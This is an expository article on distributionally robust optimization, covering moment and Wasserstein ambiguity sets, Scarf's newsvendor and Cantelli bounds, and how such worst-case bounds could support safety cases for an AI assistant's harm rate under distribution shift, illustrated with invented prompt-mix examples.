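# What distributionally robust optimization can and cannot offer AI safety under distribution shift

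## Optimizing against a set of possible distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to make decisions or train models when the probability distribution of future cases isn't known exactly. The planner specifies a set of possible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and picks the option whose average loss is lowest under the worst distribution in that set. The method comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning stock, schedules and portfolios, and machine learning researchers now use it too.

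Developers test a model on one collection of prompts and then release it to people who send different ones. This difference between the distribution in training or testing and the distribution in use is called distribution shift. DRO is appealing for AI safety because its guarantee still holds after the shift, as long as the new distribution lies inside the ambiguity set. That condition is often reasonable for a warehouse, but it is hard to meet for a chatbot that anyone can write to.

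### What ordinary training assumes

Most machine learning rests on empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the observed data. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described learning through three components. A generator draws inputs $x$ independently from a distribution $P(x)$. A "supervisor" returns an output $y$ for each input according to $P(y \mid x)$. A learning machine supplies a family of functions $f(x,\theta)$, and training picks the parameters $\theta$. The real aim is a low average loss over everything $P$ can produce, but $P$ is unknown, so the learner minimizes the average over $n$ observed examples instead:

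$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i,\theta)\big).$$

The loss $L$ measures how bad an output is. If it equals 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the average loss is the fraction of answers that are harmful.

The case for ERM rests on a convergence result. When the family of functions is not too rich, the training average approaches the true average for every function in the family simultaneously, so the learner can rely on the training average of whichever function it chooses. Vapnik's bounds hold for any $P$, but $P$ must be "fixed", and the same $P$ must generate both the training data and the future cases. If deployment draws from some other distribution $Q$, more data from $P$ improves the estimate of the average under $P$, but the learner needs the average under $Q$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge,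 Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the premise of a shared distribution the "closed-world assumption" and points out that many autonomous systems work in open worlds where it fails.

A small invented example shows what is at stake. An assistant receives 90% routine prompts, 9% ambiguous ones and 1% hostile ones. It gives a harmful answer to 0.01% of the routine prompts, 0.1% of the ambiguous prompts and 5% of the hostile prompts. Its harm rate under this nominal distribution (the reference distribution, usually the observed data) is

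$$0.90 \times 0.01\% + 0.09 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 5\% = 0.068\%.$$

That makes 68 harmful answers in 100,000 prompts, 50 of them from the 1% of prompts that are hostile. If the hostile share doubles to 2% and the routine share drops to 89%, the harm rate rises to about 118 in 100,000, even though the model is unchanged.

### One distribution, one outcome, or a set of distributions

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) compares the three standard ways operations researchers plan under uncertainty. Let $\theta$ now be any decision, such as an order quantity or the weights of a model. Let $z$ be the uncertain outcome, such as next month's demand or a prompt together with its right answer, and let $\ell(\theta,z)$ be the resulting loss.

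Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, assumes one known distribution $P$ and minimizes the expected loss under it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

ERM is the special case in which the observed data stand in for $P$. The weakness of optimizing against $P$ is that, among many candidate decisions, the one that looks best is disproportionately likely to be one whose losses $P$ understates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

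Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, drops probabilities altogether. The planner specifies a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of outcomes and prepares for the worst single one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(\theta,z).$$

This needs far less information, but a freak outcome counts as much as an everyday one, and the resulting decisions can be very cautious.

DRO keeps the averaging and moves the worst case up a level, from outcomes to distributions. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the ambiguity set, the problem is

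$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

A decision's worst-case expected loss is its largest average loss under any distribution in $\mathcal{U}$, and the planner chooses the decision that makes this loss smallest. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximization over distributions "nature's subproblem". It is hard to solve directly because the unknown is a whole probability distribution, so much of the field's mathematics is about rewriting it in a form that a computer can solve.

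If the true deployment distribution belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, the average loss under it cannot exceed the largest average loss over $\mathcal{U}$. There is no such guarantee if it lies outside $\mathcal{U}$, so the usefulness of DRO depends mostly on the choice of $\mathcal{U}$. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two extremes. DRO becomes stochastic programming when $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the true distribution, and robust optimization when $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution on $\mathcal{Z}$, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst outcome.

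The assistant makes the difference concrete. Suppose its developer also has a retrained version that is better against hostile prompts and slightly worse elsewhere, with harm rates of 0.05% on routine, 0.2% on ambiguous and 2% on hostile prompts. Suppose too that the developer is confident that ambiguous prompts will never exceed 20% of the total and hostile ones never 3%. Treating the type of prompt as the outcome and its harm rate as the loss gives these figures:

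| Criterion | Prompts considered | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | The nominal mix: 90% routine, 9% ambiguous, 1% hostile | 0.068% | 0.083% |
| DRO | The worst permitted mix: 77% routine, 20% ambiguous, 3% hostile | 0.178% | 0.139% |
| Robust optimization | Hostile prompts only | 5% | 2% |

The original version has a lower harm rate on the nominal mix, but the retrained version has a lower one on the worst permitted mix. Robust optimization favours the retrained version because it compares only worst-case harm rates. It would still do so if retraining had raised the harm rate on routine prompts to 1.9%, which would make the nominal harm rate about 26 times that of the original.

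Most accounts trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a retailer should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A few researchers continued this work over the following decades, and interest revived in the 2000s, when better convex optimization methods made larger problems solvable. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit Delage and Ye, whose 2010 work was part of this revival, with the name "distributionally robust optimization" (DRO). Early ambiguity sets mostly fixed moments such as the mean and variance. From about 2013, researchers also built sets of distributions close to the observed data, as measured by an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues covers these approaches. The older statistical term "distributional robustness" can mislead here, because Huber used it for methods that keep outliers in existing data from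 distorting an estimate, whereas DRO is mostly about future cases.

The worst-case attitude also appears in human choice, where it is called ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose proportions they do not know. Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized this preference in 1989 with a theory that has the same structure as DRO, in which a person rates each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

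### How deployment can differ from the data

A joint distribution of inputs and right outputs factors into $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. An assistant faces covariate shift when a new group of customers asks more medical questions, provided the right answers have not changed.

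In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of asking which team Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain when the right answer has become Inter Miami. The prompt is identical, so a filter that checks only prompts cannot detect the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions. Whether a request is harmful can change in the same way. A request to tidy up a folder is innocuous when the assistant can only give advice, but less so once it can delete files.

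When the mix of subpopulations changes, the distribution within each group stays the same and only the groups' shares change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the deployment distribution as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$ and the weights sum to one. If the planner allows every possible set of weights $\beta$, the worst choice puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so DRO reduces to minimizing the worst group's loss. For the original assistant, that loss is 5%. An average can hide poor performance on a small group. In Waterbirds, an image benchmark that Yang and colleagues use, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still reach nearly 99% accuracy on the training set.

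These categories overlap. A change in the mix of groups is a form of covariate shift when the group is visible in the input, but it can also alter $p(y\mid x)$ when the group is hidden. For example, if a larger share of the people who send an innocent-looking question have bad intentions, the right response to that question may change, even though no individual sender behaves differently.

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of outcomes to which it can give positive probability. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) defines a support mismatch as the case where the deployment distribution reaches inputs outside the support of the training distribution. In the three-type example, a prompt of a fourth type would be such an input, and it has weight zero in every permitted mix, however loose the limits on the other shares.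 The paper shows that the usual measure of concept shift fails under support mismatch, because probability theory leaves $p(y\mid x)$ arbitrary on a set of inputs that has probability zero, so the training distribution gives no answer for these inputs to compare with the new one. Chen and Xia instead match new inputs with training inputs, mostly close ones, and compare the answers across each pair, which only helps if someone can say which inputs are close.

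These shifts matter for safety only when they move probability towards inputs with high loss, or when the loss on the same inputs rises. If routine cooking questions give way to equally routine gardening questions, the assistant's harm rate stays the same.

### Training, stress-testing and constraining

People use the min-max problem for three distinct jobs, and the evidence each one yields is different.

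When used for training, DRO solves the whole problem, including the outer minimization, and produces a new model. This model is meant to perform better than an ERM model after a shift, though it usually has somewhat worse average performance on the original data.

A stress test keeps the model fixed and solves only the inner maximization. It finds the worst-case harm rate and the distribution that produces it. For the original assistant, that rate is 0.178%, at a mix of 77% routine, 20% ambiguous and 3% hostile prompts. The developer can also start from a harm limit and solve for the hostile share that reaches it. If the limit is 0.1% and hostile prompts displace only routine ones, the original assistant reaches it when the hostile share is about 1.64%.

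DRO can also act as a constraint on a decision. Rahimian and Mehrotra write this form as

$$\min_\theta \; h(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[g(\theta,z)] \le 0,$$

where $h$ is the cost to keep low and $g$ measures by how much a requirement fails. A developer might look for the most helpful version whose worst-case harm rate is at most 0.15%. The retrained assistant qualifies and the original does not. When the requirement is that some condition hold with at least a stated probability, it is a chance constraint.

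In training, if the outer minimization stops short of the best model, as it may well do for a large neural network, the developer loses some performance but can still measure the resulting model. In a stress test, if the inner maximization misses the worst distribution, the reported worst-case loss understates the risk. The stress test is therefore the more important use for safety claims, and also the one where an approximate answer is more dangerous. A robustly trained model needs the test as much as any other model.

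### The bound that a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe to use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). AI developers have begun to adopt it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

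Such an argument would ideally bound how often, or how badly, the system fails after deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft argument for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. Its top-level claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss of more than 10 million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty. The paper lists the target's lack of a derivation or an assessment of confidence as an open weakness of the draft.

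DRO bounds an average loss, so the kind of claim it can support depends on how the loss is defined. A loss of 1 for each harmful answer gives a frequency, while a loss in dollars or injuries gives an expected severity. Converting a frequency per prompt into a probability per quarter also requires accounting for the number of prompts. At the nominal rate of 0.068%, and if failures are independent, the assistant has about a 49% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in its first 1,000 prompts. A limit like 1 in 10,000 over three months therefore makes sense only if harm is defined as an event much rarer than a single bad answer.

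A bound also needs a stated scope. The definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues take from British defence practice covers a system "for a given application in a given operating environment". Hodge and colleagues make the same condition explicit for autonomous vehicles. Engineers specify an operational design domain, including limits on conditions such as rain and wind, and the safety guarantee doesn't apply outside it. The operating environment of a general-purpose assistant is harder to specify. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the typical setting as widespread deployment in which many users interact with the system in an open-ended way. An ambiguity set could supply part of the missing description by specifying, before release, the distributions of prompts for which the bound is supposed to hold. The developer could then check incoming prompts against that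 set.

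## Ambiguity sets built from means and variances

The oldest way to specify an ambiguity set, and the one Scarf used, is to fix a few averages. A moment ambiguity set contains every distribution on a given support whose moments match, or nearly match, stated values. The moments are usually the mean and the variance, or the mean and the covariance matrix if the outcome has several components. Kuhn and colleagues write the general form as

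$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q \text{ on } \mathcal{Z} : \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(z)] \in \mathcal{F}\,\},$$

where $f$ lists the quantities to average and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the permitted values of those averages. The assistant's limits of 20% ambiguous and 3% hostile prompts have this form too, because the hostile share is the average of a quantity that equals 1 for a hostile prompt and 0 for any other.

### Scarf's newsvendor

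In Scarf's problem, a newsvendor buys papers at a cost $c$ each before knowing the day's demand, sells them at a price $p$, and gets nothing for unsold copies. The newsvendor knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the order with the highest worst-case expected profit in terms of the critical ratio $\eta = 1 - c/p$:

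$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}.$$

If $\eta$ is below $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, the margin is too thin and the best order is zero.

Suppose a paper costs 1 dollar and sells for 5, so the margin is four times the cost and $\eta = 0.8$. With mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the rule gives an order of $100 + 10 \times 0.6/0.4 = 115$ papers. Under the worst distribution for this order, demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. The newsvendor then sells 95 papers on average, for an average profit of $5 \times 95 - 115 = 360$ dollars. An order of 100 would guarantee an average profit of only 350 dollars, and its worst distribution makes demand 80 or 120 with equal probability. The worst distribution for one decision may therefore be a mild one for another.

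If demand turns out to be normal, the best order is about 117, and the robust order of 115 lowers expected profit by only about 12 cents out of 372 dollars. Gallego and Moon (1993), in *The distribution free newsboy problem*, gave a compact proof of Scarf's rule, and their experiments with normal demand also showed no significant loss of profit over a wide range of critical ratios.

When running out is much worse than overstocking, Scarf's rule gives a much larger order than normal demand would call for. At a price of 100 dollars, $\eta$ is 0.99, and the two orders are 198 and 147. Das and colleagues explain the gap by showing that Scarf's order is also the best order for a censored Student's t-distribution with infinite variance, even though the rule assumes that the variance is finite. Wang, Glynn and Ye have criticized the two-point worst case as unrealistic and the resulting decisions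 as too conservative. Das and colleagues reply that the order is what matters in practice, not the worst-case distribution. In their experiments at high critical ratios, they mixed a small amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into exponential or lognormal demand, and the robust order did better than the order optimal for the original distribution. Most safety problems resemble the high-ratio case, since a serious failure is usually far worse than taking a precaution.

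### How often a score can reach a threshold

The same method bounds the probability of an extreme outcome. Suppose a grader gives each of an assistant's answers a harm score, where higher is worse, and the scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The developer wants to know how often a score can reach 4.

Let $\tau$ be the threshold and $t = \tau - \mu$ its distance above the mean. For any $s \ge 0$, consider the quadratic function

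$$g(z) = \left(\frac{z-\mu+s}{t+s}\right)^2.$$

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever $z \ge \tau$. Its average is therefore at least the probability of reaching $\tau$, and that average depends only on the mean and variance:

$$\Pr(z \ge \tau) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[g(z)] = \frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{(t+s)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sigma^2/t$, which gives the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality:

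$$\Pr(z \ge \tau) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

For the harm score, $t = 3$ and the bound is $1/(1+9)$, or 10%.

This is the best bound that the mean and variance alone can give, because one distribution attains it. That distribution must put all its probability at points where $g$ equals the quantity it bounds. These are 4, where $g = 1$, and 2/3, where $g = 0$. Putting probability 0.1 on 4 and 0.9 on 2/3 gives mean $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$ and variance $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1/9 = 1$, as required. Both points are positive, so knowing that scores are never negative doesn't improve the bound. If the developer knew only the mean and that scores are never negative, the bound would be Markov's $\mu/\tau$, or 25%.

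Very different distributions share these two moments:

| Distribution of the harm score (mean 1, standard deviation 1) | Chance of a score of 4 or more |
|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equally likely | 0% |
| Normal | 0.135% |
| Exponential | 1.8% |
| 2/3 with probability 0.9, 4 with probability 0.1 | 10% |

The gap widens for rarer events. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 requires a threshold about 100 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.7 for a normal distribution.

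Cantelli's inequality is a special case of a bound by Marshall and Olkin, which Kuhn and colleagues state for outcomes with any number of components. Rescale the outcome so that its components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and let $\Delta$ be the distance from the mean to the nearest point of some closed convex region. The worst-case probability of landing in that region is

$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta^2}.$$

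The formula does not include the number of components. Planners also use such bounds to turn chance constraints under known moments into ordinary constraints on means and variances.

### Estimated moments and Delage and Ye's set

In practice the developer has to estimate the mean and covariance from data. Delage and Ye's 2010 ambiguity set allows for errors in both. With $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ for the estimates, it contains every distribution $Q$ on the support that satisfies

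$$(\mathbb{E}_Q[z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_Q[z]-\hat\mu) \le \gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(z-\hat\mu)(z-\hat\mu)^\top\big] \preceq \gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. The second caps the spread around $\hat\mu$ in every direction at $\gamma_2$ times the estimated variance in that direction. Setting $\gamma_1 = 0$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$ means trusting the estimated mean exactly and treating the estimated covariance as an upper limit. Kuhn and colleagues report that, when the estimates come from independent samples, a planner can choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

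In one dimension, $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ is the largest permitted error in the mean, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the developer has graded 400 answers, and the scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the mean is 0.05, so allowing for two standard errors gives $\gamma_1 = 0.1^2 = 0.01$. If the developer also sets $\gamma_2 = 1.2$, the worst-case chance of a score of 4 or more rises from 10% to 12.4%.

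Choosing the tolerances this way requires some limit on how extreme outcomes can be, and Delage and Ye assume a bounded support. Without a limit, the sample can be badly misleading. For example, a score that equals 32.6 once in 1,000 answers and 0.97 otherwise has a mean and standard deviation of about 1. But a sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance of missing the high score, and the estimated variance would then be zero.

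The problem stays tractable for the same reason that the derivation of Cantelli's inequality worked. Searching over all distributions with given moments is equivalent, under mild conditions, to searching for the quadratic function that lies above the loss everywhere and has the smallest average. A quadratic function has finitely many coefficients, and its average depends only on the moments. The remaining difficulty is checking that the function lies above the loss at every possible outcome. The standard conditions for efficient algorithms, given in *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in the DRSP* (Delage, 2015), are that the loss is convex in the decision and piecewise concave in the uncertain outcome. The newsvendor's loss meets both. Under such conditions the whole problem becomes a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization over matrices for which reliable solvers exist.

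Moment sets can be easier to handle than a fully known distribution. Computing an exact average over a distribution with many components can take time that grows exponentially with their number, whereas the quadratic function for $d$ components has only about $d^2/2$ coefficients. However, a language model's loss generally meets neither of Delage's conditions. If the model is fixed, it no longer matters whether the loss is convex in the weights, but someone would still have to verify the quadratic bound on every prompt.

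### More data does not close the gap

As the sample grows, the estimates of the mean and covariance converge to their true values and the tolerances can shrink to $\gamma_1 = 0$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$, but the ambiguity set doesn't shrink to the true distribution. If the harm scores are normally distributed, the true chance of reaching 4 is 0.135%, but the moment bound stays at 10% even after a billion graded answers. That many answers would show directly that scores of 4 are rare, but the moment set doesn't use that evidence.

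Xu and Burer (2017), in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*, observed the same effect in numerical tests. They bounded the average optimal value of optimization problems with uncertain coefficients, using either known moments or a Wasserstein ball around the observed data. In three applications, the Wasserstein bound tightened as the sample grew, while the moment bound did not change. The Wasserstein bound converged to the true value in two of the applications. In the third it did not, but it still became tighter than the moment bound once the sample was large enough, so the moment bound can be the tighter one when there is little data.

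Singh and Zhang (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints*, combined Scarf's conditions on the mean and variance with a limit on the Wasserstein distance from the data. They applied this to monthly sales of Tesla cars in the United States, with a penalty of about 20,000 dollars for each lost sale and 10,000 for each unsold car. As they loosened the distance limit, the worst-case cost and the best order approached Scarf's values of about 121 million dollars and 12,930 cars. Scarf's solution is thus the cautious end of a range, and a tighter distance limit excludes distributions that match the mean and variance but are far from the data.

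### What the mean of a body of text could be

Unlike demand, which is already a number, prompts are strings of characters and cannot be averaged, so a moment set for text first needs a rule that turns each text into numbers. The general definition permits any such rule, but the resulting numbers limit how informative the bound can be.

One rule is to record each prompt's type. The means are then each type's share of traffic, which is easy to interpret, but they don't restrict which prompts occur within a type. The worst-case harm rate of 0.178% for the original assistant holds only if the harm rate of each type stays fixed. If the shares are the only restriction, a distribution in the set can give each type's whole share to the prompt most likely to draw a harmful answer. The bound is then 100% if every type contains one prompt that reliably draws a harmful answer.

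Embeddings carry more detail. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a model uses to represent a text. The mean and covariance of a collection of embeddings are well defined, but with 1,000 components they consist of 1,000 means and 500,500 distinct variances and covariances. If the sample has 1,000 prompts or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and Delage and Ye's formula cannot be used without some correction.

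The task is much easier if the harm score is a linear function $\theta^\top z$ of the embedding $z$. Kuhn and colleagues give a result by Popescu that reduces it to one dimension. If the embedding can have any distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the possible distributions of the score are exactly those with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and variance $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$. Cantelli's inequality then applies. For a fixed $\theta$, the developer could estimate the score's mean and variance from the scores alone. The full covariance matrix is useful mainly in training, because it gives the variance for every candidate $\theta$.

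Most vectors in the embedding space probably correspond to no text, so the worst case may rest on points that no prompt can produce, which would make the bound looser than necessary. A more serious problem is that two prompts can have nearly the same embedding when only one of them draws a harmful answer. This also makes it hard to define a meaningful distance between texts. Finally, harmful prompts may not form a convex region. If they lie on all sides of the mean, the smallest convex region that contains them includes the mean, so $\Delta = 0$ and Marshall and Olkin's bound is 100%.

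Harm scores are closer to what the developer cares about, but they depend on the model as well as the prompts, so the developer has to re-estimate their moments for each new version. The moments can also change after release, and the tolerances in the example with 400 answers cover only sampling error. If new users push both the mean and the standard deviation up to 1.5, scores could reach 4 up to 26.5% of the time, about twice the 12.4% that the developer calculated. A graded score still lets the developer turn an assumption about the average and spread in deployment into a bound on extreme cases, but the mean of a harmful-or-not score is the harm rate itself, so a developer who assumes its value in deployment has assumed what the safety case is supposed to establish.

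## Wasserstein ambiguity sets

Unlike a moment set, a Wasserstein ambiguity set uses the whole sample. It contains every distribution that results from moving the observed probability between outcomes, as long as the average distance moved stays within a limit called the radius. Probability may move to outcomes that never occurred in the data. The planner must define the distance between any two outcomes, and can shrink the radius as the sample grows so that the set converges to the true distribution.

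### Transport plans and the ball

The distance between two single outcomes, $d(z',z)$, is the ground distance. A transport plan $\pi$ between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ specifies how much probability goes from each outcome $z'$ to each outcome $z$. Formally, it is a joint distribution of $(z',z)$ in which $z'$ has distribution $P$ and $z$ has distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

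$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z',z)\sim\pi}\,[d(z',z)].$$

Suppose any two of the assistant's three prompt types are at distance 1. Turning the nominal mix (90% routine, 9% ambiguous, 1% hostile) into the worst mix the developer permitted earlier (77%, 20% and 3%) requires moving 11% of traffic from routine to ambiguous and 2% from routine to hostile. The distance between the two mixes is therefore 0.13.

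Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, build the ambiguity set as a ball around the observed data. Let $\hat P_n$ be the distribution that gives probability $1/n$ to each of the observed outcomes $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_n$. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q \text{ on } \mathcal{Z} : W_1(\hat P_n, Q) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

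The ground distance determines which changes count as small. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) compares the brightness histograms of three versions of a picture. The planner has a low-contrast copy, the true picture has more contrast, and a third version is too dark to show much detail. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how unevenly one distribution reweights another, the dark version is closer to the copy (2.33) than the true picture is (5.05). Any Kullback–Leibler ball around the copy that includes the true picture therefore also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distances from the copy are 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can include the true picture and exclude the dark one. The divergence compares the histograms one brightness level at a time and does not account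 for level 100 being closer to level 101 than to level 200.

The ground distance also determines which kinds of shift the ball covers. If an outcome is a prompt together with its right answer, the planner can set the distance between outcomes with different answers to infinity, and the ball then covers only covariate shift. If that distance is finite, the ball also covers some concept shift.

### From infinitely many distributions to a single price

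Duality replaces the search over every distribution in the ball with a choice of one number $\lambda \ge 0$, the penalty per unit of distance moved.

Take any distribution $Q$ in the ball and a transport plan $\pi$ that reaches it from the data at an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. (The model is fixed here, so $\ell(z)$ stands for $\ell(\theta,z)$.) Subtracting the cost of movement from the loss and adding it back changes nothing:

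$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda d(\hat z,z)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(\hat z,z)\big].$$

The last term is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. In the other term, the probability that starts at $\hat z_i$ contributes most if all of it goes to the outcome where the loss minus the cost of getting there is highest. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z)] \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\sup_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda d(\hat z_i,z)\big\}.$$

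The right-hand side no longer depends on $Q$, so it bounds the loss under every distribution in the ball. The bound holds for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, so we choose the value that makes it lowest. This is a minimization over one number, and evaluating each candidate value requires finding the worst nearby outcome for each data point.

This bound is useful because its lowest value equals the worst-case expected loss exactly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved this for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Gao and Kleywegt, and independently Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, extended the result to much more general losses and spaces. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, later gave a short proof that needs little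 more than a technical measurability condition. They treat the worst-case loss as a function of the radius. This function is concave because a mixture of two distributions needs at most the corresponding mixture of their radii. The multiplier that gives the lowest bound is the function's slope, or how much the worst-case loss rises per unit of extra radius. The proof requires neither a convex loss nor numerical data, so the duality also applies to text, although the inner maximum is hard to compute there.

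In the three-type example, the calculation is short. With a radius of 0.05 and all distances equal to 1, at most 5% of traffic can move. The most damaging move is from routine to hostile, which raises the harm rate of that traffic by 4.99 percentage points. The worst mix is 85% routine, 9% ambiguous and 6% hostile, and its harm rate is

$$0.85\times0.01\% + 0.09\times0.1\% + 0.06\times5\% \approx 0.32\%,$$

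compared with 0.068% on the nominal mix. The best price is 4.99 percentage points, at which moving a routine prompt to hostile exactly breaks even. No move is then profitable, so the inner maxima average 0.068%, and the budget adds $0.05 \times 4.99\% \approx 0.25\%$. The two sides agree.

The developer's worst permitted mix lies well outside this ball, at distance 0.13, yet its harm rate is only 0.178%, so a larger shift can be less harmful than a smaller one. The retrained assistant has a worst-case harm rate of about 0.18% over the ball, and its worst case is better than the original's at any radius above about 0.005.

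These figures depend on the ground distance as much as on the radius. If hostile prompts were at distance 10 from the other types, the same radius would allow only 0.5% of traffic to become hostile, and the worst-case harm rate would be 0.093%.

### Where the worst case puts the probability

Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most $n+1$ points, where $n$ is the number of data points. All the probability at each data point stays there or moves to a single other outcome, except that at one data point it may split between two outcomes. A stress test therefore produces a list of altered cases that a developer can inspect.

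When the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the worst case is found by moving the prompts closest to the harmful region into it first, until the budget runs out. Suppose a developer has logged 1,000 prompts. One draws a harmful answer, 20 lie at distance 0.5 from the nearest prompt that would draw one, and the remaining 979 lie at distance 2. A radius of 0.02 gives a total budget of 20 units. Moving the 20 close prompts uses 10 units, and the remaining 10 units are enough to move five of the distant ones. The worst-case harm rate is thus 26 in 1,000, or 2.6%, compared with 0.1% in the log.

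Blanchet and Murthy express the worst-case probability of harm as the probability, under the nominal distribution, of landing within a certain distance of the harmful region, except that points at exactly that distance may count only in part. In the example that distance is 2, and the budget covers only some of the prompts at that distance. The developer doesn't need to estimate anything about the deployment distribution, but does need to know how close each logged prompt is to failure.

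In *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints*, Esteban-Pérez and Morales (2019) argue that the worst case may be an implausible distribution with all its probability on a single point, and that guarding against it can make decisions needlessly conservative. They add information about which regions are more probable than others. For instance, a developer might require that ambiguous prompts remain at least as common as hostile ones.

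Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, criticize the single overall budget because the worst case can use all of it in one region. They divide the outcomes into regions and give each its own budget. They reason that, with enough samples, the transport cost between the data and the true distribution should be spread fairly evenly. This argument is good when the gap comes from sampling error but weaker when people cause the shift, since a new group of users may change the traffic in only one region.

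### The slope of the loss

Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so that $|\ell(z)-\ell(z')| \le L\,d(z,z')$ for all pairs of outcomes. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. At the price $\lambda = L$, no move is profitable, because the loss never rises faster than the cost. Every inner maximum is then just the loss at the data point, and the dual bound becomes

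$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\hat z_i) + \varepsilon L.$$

The worst-case expected loss is at most the average loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant $L$. A result by Gao and Kleywegt implies that this bound is exact at every radius if the loss keeps rising at the rate $L$ arbitrarily far from the data. The bound can also be exact up to some radius if enough probability is where the loss is steepest. This happens in the three-type example, where routine prompts make up 90% of traffic and would run out only if the radius exceeded 0.9.

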